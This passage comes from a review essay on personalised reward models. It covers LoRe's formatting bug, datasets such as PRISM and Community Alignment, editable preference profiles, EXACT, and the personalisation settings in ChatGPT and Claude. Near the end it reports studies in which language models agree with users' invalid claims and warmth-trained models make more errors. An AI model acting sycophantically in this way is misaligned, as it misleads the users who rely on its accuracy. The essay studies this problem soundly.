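An error in the data probably explains much of this. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. LoRe could use this punctuation to identify the preferred answer, even in the test data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers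 alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model it started from. They also corrected a reference vector, which the code had taken from an internal layer instead of the layer that computes the score.

Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug affected the published figures. It is unclear how much, since the published accuracy was 71 per cent, not 98. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the experiments on Reddit summaries or PersonalLLM.

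### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment both record which person made each choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Community Alignment and compared it with PRISM in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
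| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | none | 2,582 |

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries. Community Alignment's annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and choose among four answers at each turn.

The datasets also differ in how varied the answers are. Language models tend to express similar values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four answers to everyday prompts, each set from a single model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that favoured traditional values.

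To test how much this uniformity can obscure differences in values, they had a GPT-4o judge act as an annotator with one consistent preference. It chose among PRISM's original answers, always picking the one closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on its choices hardly moved towards that value, with win rates near chance. When the judge instead chose among four answers that a model had written in response to a single prompt asking for diverse values, fine-tuning on its choices raised win rates to around 70 to 90 per cent. Community Alignment uses these more varied answers, so it should reveal differences in values that can't be seen in PRISM.

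### Splitting the weights in two

Eldagla and colleagues used both datasets to ask what personal weights add to a good set of common ones. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each user's weights as a shared part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

The vector e(x,y) is the frozen representation of the prompt and answer from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score reward model. The columns of V are the base rewards, w̄ holds the shared weights, and δ_u holds the differences between user u's weights and the shared ones. Both w̄ and δ_u can have negative entries. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal rewards. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves one reward model for everybody, and the resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the personal weights contributed.

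The Community Alignment test used 200 annotators who had each judged at least 50 pairs in English, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. The original reward model picked the preferred answer in 64.0 per cent of unseen pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition was 3.0 percentage points more accurate, and the corrected LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs, on which it was 99.5 per cent accurate.

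All of the 3-point gain came from the shared weights. The personal parts contributed −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Removing the penalty on the personal parts made no difference, and neither did testing only the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs.

Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 annotators, then kept the base rewards and shared weights fixed and fitted a personal part for each of the other 60. These new users benefited no more than users seen in training.

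| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss after five pairs is within the variation between runs, so it isn't enough to conclude that personalisation does harm. But personalisation doesn't help in any row, even though PReF did so well with simulated users after five to 20 choices.

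The result was the same on PRISM. The shared weights raised accuracy on one split from 59.0 to 63.3 per cent, but a direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else.

### Planted preferences

A method that finds no personal preferences might simply be unable to find them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues made 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes across ten concepts, and had all of them judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. In one run, the accuracies were:

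| Weights used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direction for everyone | 52.2 |
| Another user's direction | 57.7 |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91.1 |
| The planted direction | 100 |

Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points, against roughly zero on the real data.

They also planted preferences in PRISM itself. They kept the representations of the real answers, removed any existing preference along one direction, and then gave one group of users a strong preference for that direction and another group a strong preference against it. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, with about as many pairs per user as in the real data. A user's own direction predicted worse than a common one before the change (54.2 against 57.3 per cent) and far better after it (87.7 against 57.3 per cent).

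These controls rule out a broken method, but both made the task easier than it is with real people. The artificial users never made a mistake, and pairs they were nearly indifferent about were left out. The signal in PRISM was also very strong. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two answers typically differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of their total difference. The weaker of the two injected signals was half the typical total difference, about 32 times as large as that. There were also only two groups, so hundreds of users shared each planted taste.

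Even under these conditions, the profiles described individuals imperfectly. In a separate test on artificial users, Eldagla and colleagues found that about half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's planted direction than to their owner's.

### What the shared weights mean

The shared direction improves predictions, so it would be useful to know what it rewards. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for 11 concepts. As in Nadaf's study, they derived the concept directions from contrasting texts, here written by a language model. Seven of the concepts aligned with the shared direction more closely than random directions did. Confidence aligned most closely, but its cosine was only 0.077, so it accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the shared direction's squared length.

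The concept directions depended on which model wrote the texts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
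| Repetition | −0.25 |

For repetition, the directions from the two models' texts are partly opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts agreed closely (0.85 to 0.99). A developer who reported that a population dislikes repetition could get the opposite result by changing the model that wrote the examples. This problem affects any design that locates attributes by contrasting generated texts. Averaging over several models, as Eldagla and colleagues suggest, seems a sensible minimum.

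The shared direction also depends on which annotators it is fitted to. Separate fits to two halves of 941 annotators predicted choices equally well and ranked pairs almost identically, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.37. As with length and detail in the earlier example, very different weights can fit the same choices. Since the choices of about 470 people don't determine the weights, 15 choices by one person won't either.

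### Too few choices

The simplest explanation for the missing personal signal is a lack of data. When choices are close to toss-ups and base rewards are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a logistic regression weight is roughly 2/√n for n pairs, or 0.89 for five pairs, 0.52 for 15 and 0.13 for 225. The typical PRISM user has about 15 pairs, so if someone's weight on formality differed from the average by 0.3, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

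Community Alignment should do better, but its 225 pairs are probably not all independent. One choice among four answers yields three pairs, so the 225 may come from only about 75 decisions, which would raise the standard error to 0.23.

Accuracy is also insensitive to small differences between people. In a simple model with normally distributed scores and noise, where the personal part of a score gap varies 30 per cent as much as the shared part, knowing everyone's weights perfectly would raise accuracy from about 66.7 to 67.5 per cent. If the personal part varied 50 per cent as much, the gain would be about 2 percentage points. Weights estimated from a few dozen decisions would capture only some of that gain. The result on Community Alignment is therefore hard to reconcile with large personal differences of the kind the method can represent, but moderate ones could have gone undetected.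 The small variation between runs doesn't rule out moderate differences, because those runs reuse the same 200 people.

### Preferences that the weights can't represent

People may also differ in ways that a fixed set of weights misses. Someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about medicine has strong preferences about length, yet their average weight on length could be zero. Reward Basis Decomposition keeps each person's weights the same for every prompt, whereas ArmoRM's gating network would allow weights to vary with the prompt.

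The backbone, Skywork, may be another obstacle because it learned its representation by predicting pooled preferences. That training does little to preserve information about properties that half of people like and half dislike. The planted preferences can't test this, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions in that representation. Repeating the study with a backbone that has had no preference training would be more informative. A larger model of the same kind may not help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter reward model predicted user-specific preferences worse than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

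### How much people differ

It is also possible that people mostly agree about these answers. *Personalized RewardBench* found that reward models with no information about the user still beat chance, and attributes this to overlap between personal and general preferences. The shared weights in Eldagla and colleagues' study worked as well for new annotators as for those in the training data. However, they transferred poorly to another dataset. The weights learned from PRISM were right on only 59.8 per cent of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 63.6 per cent for the unadapted reward model.

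Zhang, Milli and colleagues have the best evidence that people differ. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, with national samples from the same five countries, participants chose among answers written to express different values. Within every country, their average choices spread widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each dimension. People choosing at random among the three value-coded answers would have had average scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers don't report whether a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others, as a preference profile requires.

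*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no settled preference between two answers and produce one because the task requires it. Collecting more judgements of this kind would not reveal a profile, because there would be none to find. Showing annotators some of the same pairs twice, weeks apart, would give an idea of how common this is.

People differ reliably in how they use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, one for how generously they rate and one for how steeply their ratings rise with the reward model's score. This reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.6 per cent but left accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3 per cent. The method almost guaranteed the unchanged accuracy, because rescaling one person's scores doesn't alter their order unless the scale flips, so the result isn't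 evidence against personal taste. It does show a problem with measuring personalisation by how well a system predicts ratings, since the system can improve by learning that someone rates harshly without learning which answers they like.

### Tests with real people

Simulated users have known, consistent preferences that the tested method can usually express, and real people may not. The same limitation applies to the large gains that Wang, Mu and colleagues report from adapting experts to reversed preferences. Studies that involve real people often use them for a different part of the evaluation. *PREFER* (2026), which presents a system for personalised review summaries, used people to judge summary quality but tested adaptation to changing preferences in simulation.

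Other judges are a poor substitute for the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict human ratings of personalised answers, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only around 0.3 with those ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately, and the paper concludes that the person an answer is meant for should ideally judge it.

The best remaining evidence for personal weights is LoRe's result on Reddit summaries, where 40 real annotators chose between two summaries of a post. LoRe beat a shared reward model by 5.6 points when it learned from 100 pairs per training user, and by 2.8 points with 150. Because the lead halved with a little more data, it could mean that LoRe was better at learning what the annotators had in common. Bose and colleagues did not test LoRe with the same weights for everyone, which would have shown whether the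 lead came from the personal weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same 40 annotators and reports about 3,750 labelled pairs for each, enough to estimate even small personal differences. Running Eldagla and colleagues' comparison on these pairs would show whether it found no personal signal in PRISM and Community Alignment because those datasets have too few choices from each person.

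## Letting people read and change their own weights

A few dozen choices reveal little about one person's attribute weights, but people usually know something about their own tastes. A developer could therefore show someone their estimated preference profile and ask what is wrong with it. Seeing the profile, correcting it, and having the correction change the answers are separate abilities, and a system can offer one without the others. Anyone can read PrefPalette's community profiles, but members can't correct them. Editing one of SARM's weights changes the scores of some answers, but not what any language model writes. A slider for warmth can change a chatbot's answers without showing users anything the system has inferred about them.

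### From reasons to named dimensions

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested ways for people to see and correct their own weights, with about 900 participants. The problem they address is that two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that the small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet didn't, but a standard preference model has no such assumption built in.

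Language models do tend to give sensible reasons when prompted to explain a choice in words. Wojtowicz and colleagues use those reasons to build a list of dimensions for a subject such as films:

1. They draw 100 pairs of options, ranging from similar to very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into named dimensions, with a description of the low and high end of each.
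4. For each dimension, the model compares options two at a time and decides which has more of it. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgements into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in an embedding model's representation that best predicts the scores.

The embedding model turns each option a into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ(a). If s_k(a) is the option's score on dimension k, the last step looks for the direction v that minimises

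$$\sum_a\big(s_k(a)-v^{\top}\varphi(a)\big)^2+\alpha_k\|v\|^2$$

where α_k sets a penalty on large entries in v. The gap between two options along this direction then estimates how much they differ on the dimension. With ten dimensions, the preference model has to learn only ten weights for each person instead of 4,096.

For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity, humour and suspense. For moral dilemmas, they include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and financial prudence. As in Calderon and colleagues' method, each dimension has a name from the start. But the name is only as accurate as the regression, because the preference model uses the direction rather than the language model's scores.

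### How an edit enters the estimate

After each choice, the participant sees three statements about the dimensions on which the two options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Each statement has one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" through "are indifferent to" up to "love". The level shown reflects only that choice, not a running estimate of the person's weights. Participants can accept or remove each statement in one version of the task, and change its level in the other.

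Suppose the five levels for action intensity are scored −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A participant picks an action film because of its lead actor. The suggested rating for action is "love", which they change to "indifferent". After each of their next two choices, they keep the suggested "like". Their average for action is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, compared with 1.33 if they had kept all three suggestions.

The averages for all ten dimensions form a list θ̄, which enters the estimate as a prior, a starting belief that the choices can override. Wojtowicz and colleagues first multiply the list by a constant, so that its overall size matches that of the weights estimated from choices alone. Writing u_t for the chosen option's lead over the rejected one on each dimension in choice t, they then find the weights θ that minimise

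$$-\sum_t\log\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}u_t\big)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises large weights. The third pulls the weights towards the person's feedback, with strength μ.

This pull matters most when there are few choices. If two options differ by 1 unit on a dimension and the person is about equally likely to pick either, their choice adds about 0.25 to the weight of the data. With μ at 1, the feedback counts for two thirds of the estimate after two choices and a sixth after 20. In the experiments, feedback also improved predictions most early in the session, and the estimates with and without it later converged.

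### Two preregistered experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and ran two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 people on films. Each participant made 20 choices. In the first experiment, they chose which action was more ethical or understandable, and in the second, which film they would rather watch right now. A third of the participants only made choices, a third could also accept or remove statements, and a third could change the levels.

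The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each of a person's choices from their other choices. For the choices-only group, they compared the named dimensions with ten random directions. For the other groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the feedback. The table gives the gains in percentage points, first with settings tuned on other participants and then with the settings used during the experiment. Bracketed gains were not statistically significant. The last column shows how strongly participants preferred the profile that used their feedback, on a six-point scale where positive values favour that profile.

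| | Gain, tuned settings | Gain, live settings | Preference for profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named over random dimensions | 8.1 | 7.3 | |
| Dilemmas: accept or remove | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas: change the level | 2.3 | (1.1) | 0.64 |
| Films: named over random dimensions | 6.8 | 4.6 | |
| Films: accept or remove | (−0.7) | (0.1) | 1.07 |
| Films: change the level | 2.6 | (0.5) | 1.37 |

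The 8.1-point gain means between one and two more correct predictions in 20. Random directions are easy to beat, however, because ten of them capture on average about 0.2 per cent of the variation between options in a 4,096-dimensional space, while the named dimensions capture about 15 per cent. The named dimensions did about as well as unnamed principal components on films and better on dilemmas, so naming them did not reduce accuracy.

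Every model in the comparison learned from the participant's own choices, so the experiments don't show whether personal weights predict a person's choices better than the average participant's weights would. On PRISM and Community Alignment, they did not.

The gains from feedback are smaller and less consistent. Accepting or removing statements worked better for dilemmas, and changing the level worked better for films. The comparison also cannot show how much the edits contributed. Even when someone accepts every suggestion, their weights are pulled towards a prior made from the average differences between the options they chose and the ones they rejected, and that alone might improve predictions. A prior built from the unedited suggestions would have been a useful control.

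### Liking a profile that predicts no better

Film participants who accepted or removed statements clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback, although it predicted their choices no better than the profile without it. This mismatch appears in more groups under the settings used in the live experiment, which produced the profiles that participants judged. Under those settings, feedback did not significantly improve predictions in either film group or in the dilemma group that changed levels. All three groups still preferred the profile with their feedback and gave higher ratings to its prediction of a new choice.

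People may simply have recognised what they had clicked a few minutes earlier. Someone who has said several times that they love suspense will probably approve of a profile with suspense at the top. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that preferences about films are easier to put into words, which would fit the stronger approval for films.

The edited profiles might also be more accurate in ways that can't be measured with 20 choices. A person may know that they dislike war films even though no war film came up. But until someone tests the profiles on further choices, a person's approval is evidence only that they find their profile plausible. A company that judged its profiles by user satisfaction could make them more flattering without making them more accurate.

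### Dimensions for chatbot answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues also built 15 dimensions for answers written by language models, including conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance and depth. They evaluated these only offline, with no participants, and the results were much weaker than for films or dilemmas. The dimensions captured 6.2 per cent of the variation between answers, or 14 per cent of what the best 15 directions could capture. For films, the figures were 14.6 and 47 per cent.

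The 6.2 per cent is the share of the differences between answers in the embedding that the dimensions explain, not the share of people's preferences. Much of the rest could be differences in subject matter that nobody cares about. But the list would also be harder to edit, because its dimensions overlap far more than those for films. It contains both "conciseness" and "efficiency", and both "actionability" and "practicality". A user who lowered one dimension in a pair might see little effect because the other still favoured the same answers.

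### What a changed weight can do

Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants corrected a profile, and the correction changed a prediction. For an assistant, it also has to change what the policy writes. If λ is again the strength of the penalty for drift, the policy that does best in reinforcement learning, as Sahu and Wells (2026) set out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, is

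$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If a user raises the weight on attribute k by Δ, the odds of the policy writing answer B instead of answer A are multiplied by

$$e^{\,\Delta\,(a_k(x,B)-a_k(x,A))/\lambda}$$

In the example at the start, raising the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 2 gave the short answer another 1.05 points relative to the long one. With λ at 1, this multiplies the odds that the policy writes the short answer by 2.9. If the policy previously wrote the short answer once in 100 attempts and the long one otherwise, it now writes the short one about three times in 100. The user will probably not notice the difference, despite having quadrupled the weight. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 36,000, and the policy almost always writes the short answer. A low λ also makes overoptimisation more likely.

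Changing a weight also has no effect if all the answers the policy is likely to write score the same on that attribute. If the detector measures something other than the attribute it is named for, the answers will change in a way the user didn't ask for.

### Choosing among samples

The simplest way to apply a user's new weights is to put them in the reward model and use it for best-of-n selection. The weights take effect on the next question without any training, but the system has to write and score n answers for every one it shows. PReF does something similar with revisions of one answer.

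Selection can only return an answer that is among the samples. If the policy writes a short answer once in 100 attempts on average, 16 samples will include one only about 15 per cent of the time, and even 100 samples will include none more than a third of the time. Selection therefore suits attributes on which the policy's answers already vary, but works badly for users with unusual tastes.

### Training on the changed reward

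A developer can instead train the policy on the reward with its new weights. Generating each answer then takes no more compute than usual, but each change of weights requires another training run and another stored version of the policy. That may be practical for a few presets, but not for sliders that millions of people can adjust.

Changing the weights can still have only a small effect after training. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained policies on rewards adapted to creativity or rigour, the policies won only slightly more comparisons than they lost. A small change in a weight may also leave the gaps between scores too small for reinforcement learning to use.

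Sahu and Wells train one policy, instead of many, to still perform well when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. They report better results than earlier methods on unseen mixtures of objectives, including a test based on ArmoRM. Training this way protects users from a policy fitted too closely to other people's tastes. But everyone gets the same policy, so a user's correction doesn't change it.

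### Steering during generation

A system can also steer a policy while it writes, for example by changing the model's internal features. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to turn the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down inside two frozen Gemma-2 models. The larger model then fitted the preference data better, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.7 to 0. Ordinary preference training of the whole model left the score at 77.8.

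Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features needed to satisfy preferences overlap with those needed for mathematics. In their experiment, the network selected and adjusted an average of 58 features at a time. A user who changed a single feature might do far less damage, but anyone offering such a control would still need to test abilities that seem unrelated to the feature's label.

Another method, Drift, changes the probabilities of the next word. A smaller model estimates how each attribute would shift those probabilities, and Drift adds up the shifts according to the user's weights. The weights can take any value. However, the smaller model has to run alongside the main one, and each additional attribute requires more computation.

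The simplest method is to write the user's attributes into the prompt, which requires no second model and no access to the policy's internals. However, a word such as "concise" doesn't specify an exact weight, and the policy may ignore it or interpret it differently from the reward model's detector.

### EXACT: choosing attributes for each prompt

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) uses the prompt but lets the attributes vary with the question. In their example, a user preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe and flowing prose for advice on last-minute revision, so a single weight on structure would be wrong for one of the two.

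EXACT has a fixed list of 42 attributes, including formal, concise, vivid, empathetic, analytic and utilitarian. For each of a user's past preference pairs, it looks for the three attributes A that most favour the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

$$\max_{A}\;\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x,A)-\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x,A)$$

Here π is an ordinary language model, and A is a list of words added to the prompt x. EXACT picks the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, and then a third. This takes 123 trials, whereas checking every set of three would take 11,480. On real data, this method achieved 90 to 97 per cent of the best possible value.

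When the user asks something new, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's three attributes to the question, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". Finding them takes about 5 per cent of the total response time. Each attribute is either on the list for that prompt or absent, so there are no numerical weights.

Yu and colleagues tested EXACT with three language models on PRISM and on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of unseen pairs that each method got right.

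| | PRISM: Llama | PRISM: Gemma | PRISM: Qwen | Summaries: Llama | Summaries: Gemma | Summaries: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Separate reward model per user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

EXACT leads in five of the six columns, but the samples are very small. Each PRISM run used ten users with about four test pairs each. With only 40 pairs, chance alone should move the result by 7 or 8 points between groups of users. Yu and colleagues report a spread of about 1 point or less over three groups, which is hard to explain. Their random split could also put two pairs with the same PRISM prompt on opposite sides of the split, so EXACT might find attributes that it had already fitted to the test prompt.

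They also compared EXACT with a version that used one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts. Choosing attributes for each prompt scored 6 to 9 points higher on the summaries. This test counted a pair as correct if the attributes moved the model towards the preferred answer, even if the other answer was still more probable. EXACT's figures for Llama and Gemma are the same here as in the main table, so the main table may compare results on two different measures.

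The gain from choosing attributes by prompt fits the idea that one fixed profile is too rigid, but it doesn't show that the attributes are specific to the user. Most people may want steps in a recipe, for example, so attributes taken from a stranger's history with similar prompts might have worked just as well.

EXACT also changed the model's answers. Gemini-3-Flash was shown a user's past choices and judged which of two new answers suited that user better. It preferred EXACT's answers to the unpersonalised model's in 72 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for Drift and 64 to 71 per cent for separate reward models. The test covered 150 prompts from ten users, who did not judge the answers themselves.

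People could easily read and edit EXACT's attribute lists, but Yu and colleagues did not test edits. For one user, all ten test questions matched just two of the eight stored prompts, so correcting the attributes for the other six would not have changed any of the ten answers. A usable version would need to show people which stored prompt had shaped an answer, or apply a correction to the attributes of every similar prompt.

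### Settings in ChatGPT and Claude

Commercial assistants already let users change the tone of answers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four settings: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can ask for more or less of each. The settings first appeared on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI specifies that a less warm answer should keep the same length and completeness, which is sensible because a colder answer could easily become shorter.

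ChatGPT also offers preset personalities. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, along with a default. According to the page, if someone asks for an email draft or code, ChatGPT follows the request and its context instead of the personality. A saved memory that the user likes serious answers, or an instruction in the conversation, may also override a playful preset.

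OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* says developers can get a similar effect by writing instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation. Whatever method ChatGPT itself uses, its settings work as requests that compete with other requests. They give users some control over the answers, but users have to state their preferences themselves, and the settings pages don't describe any estimate of those preferences from past choices.

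Memory features come closer to an inferred profile. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary of information that ChatGPT may use to personalise answers, including preferences picked up from past chats. Where the summary is available, users can read it and type in corrections. But the summary may leave details out, and the list of sources that can appear under an answer may be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting the original.

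Anthropic offers similar controls for Claude's memory. Users can see what Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete any of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs. Each project has its own memory, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, so a correction in one project may not affect answers in another.

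Both companies therefore show users some of what their systems have inferred, but as saved notes rather than attribute weights. A user might find a note that they like short answers and another that they want thorough explanations. They could correct either one, but they couldn't tell from the notes which preference will count for more in the next answer.

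## Which attributes users should be able to set

ChatGPT's settings cover only tone and layout. A reward model with named attributes could offer many more, such as accuracy, agreement with the user or political outlook, and its developers would have to decide which ones users may change. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists nine benefits and eleven risks of adapting a language model to each user, without ranking either by likelihood or severity. Many of the benefits come with a matching risk. For example, a more useful assistant is also easier to become dependent on.

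### The case for user control

The five-country survey suggests that people differ in what they want from an assistant, but systems struggle to infer these differences from past choices alone. This favours letting people say what they want over having a system infer it.

A single averaged reward can also override a minority, such as the four annotators in ten who wanted long answers in the earlier example. The average often reflects only a few people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reports that five contractors supplied half of the data for WebGPT, a question-answering system, and that about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of an Anthropic dataset. When asked what a wedding looks like, WebGPT gave priority to Western and American customs. Recruiting more varied annotators would change whose tastes dominate, but an average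 would still leave some people out. This is a reason to adapt to users in some way, though letting them choose between several defaults, each made by a different community, might be enough.

People can contest a weight only if they can see it. Someone who keeps getting gushing replies can't tell whether the assistant has inferred that they like warmth or gushes at everyone. A visible weight on warmth would settle the question and let them change it. This works only if the weight really affects the answers and the user understands what else it affects. Turning up brevity, for example, may make the answers less correct, as in the worked example at the start.

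Kirk and colleagues propose limiting user control in three tiers. The first is the law, which rules out content such as incitement to genocide whatever the user wants. Providers then add their own limits, so one might allow far-left or far-right values and another only centrist ones. Users can choose freely within those limits. Kirk and colleagues suggest complete freedom over reading complexity, style and what the system remembers, because these create few risks to others.

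### The case against

Some attribute settings affect people other than the user. A parent who sets an assistant to confirm their beliefs about vaccines is also choosing for their child. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments, then posts them online. The user's autonomy doesn't justify either choice.

Users may also choose what harms them, such as being told they are right when they aren't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how far each answer in preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gaps were often largest where the user was right, so people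 don't seem to want flattery in general. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

A preference profile can also expose its owner, and a readable one is easier to misuse. Wang, Mu and colleagues warn of this in the ethics statement for their sparse mixture of experts, and add that a reward model fitted closely to one person could bypass safety constraints or reinforce addictive use. They did not test for any of these harms.

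### Sorting attributes by what is at stake

How much freedom users have to set an attribute should depend on who a bad setting would harm and whether the user would notice it. For example, users can see when an answer is too short, but they may not notice when it is false.

| Attributes | What can go wrong | Would the user notice? | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: length, formality, headings | Missing detail, awkward tone | Usually | Free choice |
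| Stance: warmth, directness, agreement | Undeserved approval | Often not | Free choice of tone, limits on agreement |
| Values: tradition, achievement, political outlook | One-sided answers | Rarely, if the system inferred the value | Only at the user's request |
| Floors: accuracy, refusal of harm | False or dangerous answers | Rarely | Users can ask for more, never for less |

Existing attribute lists don't cover all four groups. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) includes style (formality, verbosity), stance (supportiveness, empathy) and ten values, but nothing that measures accuracy. A control panel built on that list couldn't enforce a minimum standard of accuracy. ArmoRM has attributes for correctness and safety but none for warmth.

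The sorting also assumes that a developer can change an attribute in one group without affecting attributes in another. Experiments with style and warmth suggest this is often false.

### Style preferences and correctness

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 language models on ten sets of questions with known answers, from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Simulated users had preferences about how the model should explain its answer, for example with little jargon or plenty of empathy. Each preference has a desired level v_j and a weight w_j, so "low jargon, very important" and "high jargon, very important" are different profiles. A grader g_j scores how well answer r meets each preference, and a successful answer must satisfy

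$$\text{Correct}(r)=1\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j w_j\,g_j(r,v_j)\ \text{as high as possible}$$

Correctness is outside the sum here, so no amount of empathy can make up for a wrong answer.

The models answered 65.2 per cent of the questions correctly when they saw only the question, 61.8 per cent when they also had the user's full profile, and 60.1 per cent when they had to find out the user's preferences by asking. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 12.1 per cent. It rose by 5.4 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

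Li, Bose and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to having to satisfy preferences while solving a problem. This is plausible, since a user who doesn't want advanced mathematics rules out some methods. But they didn't test a prompt with an equally long set of irrelevant instructions, which might also have lowered accuracy. Their profiles also combine several preferences, so a single setting for length may reduce accuracy much less. Even so, developers should check how each setting affects accuracy before letting users set style freely.

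### Warmth, supportiveness and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth causes sycophancy. They rewrote a model's answers in 3,667 exchanges to sound warmer while conveying the same content, and trained five models on them. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When users added a false belief to the question, the gap grew to 11 points.

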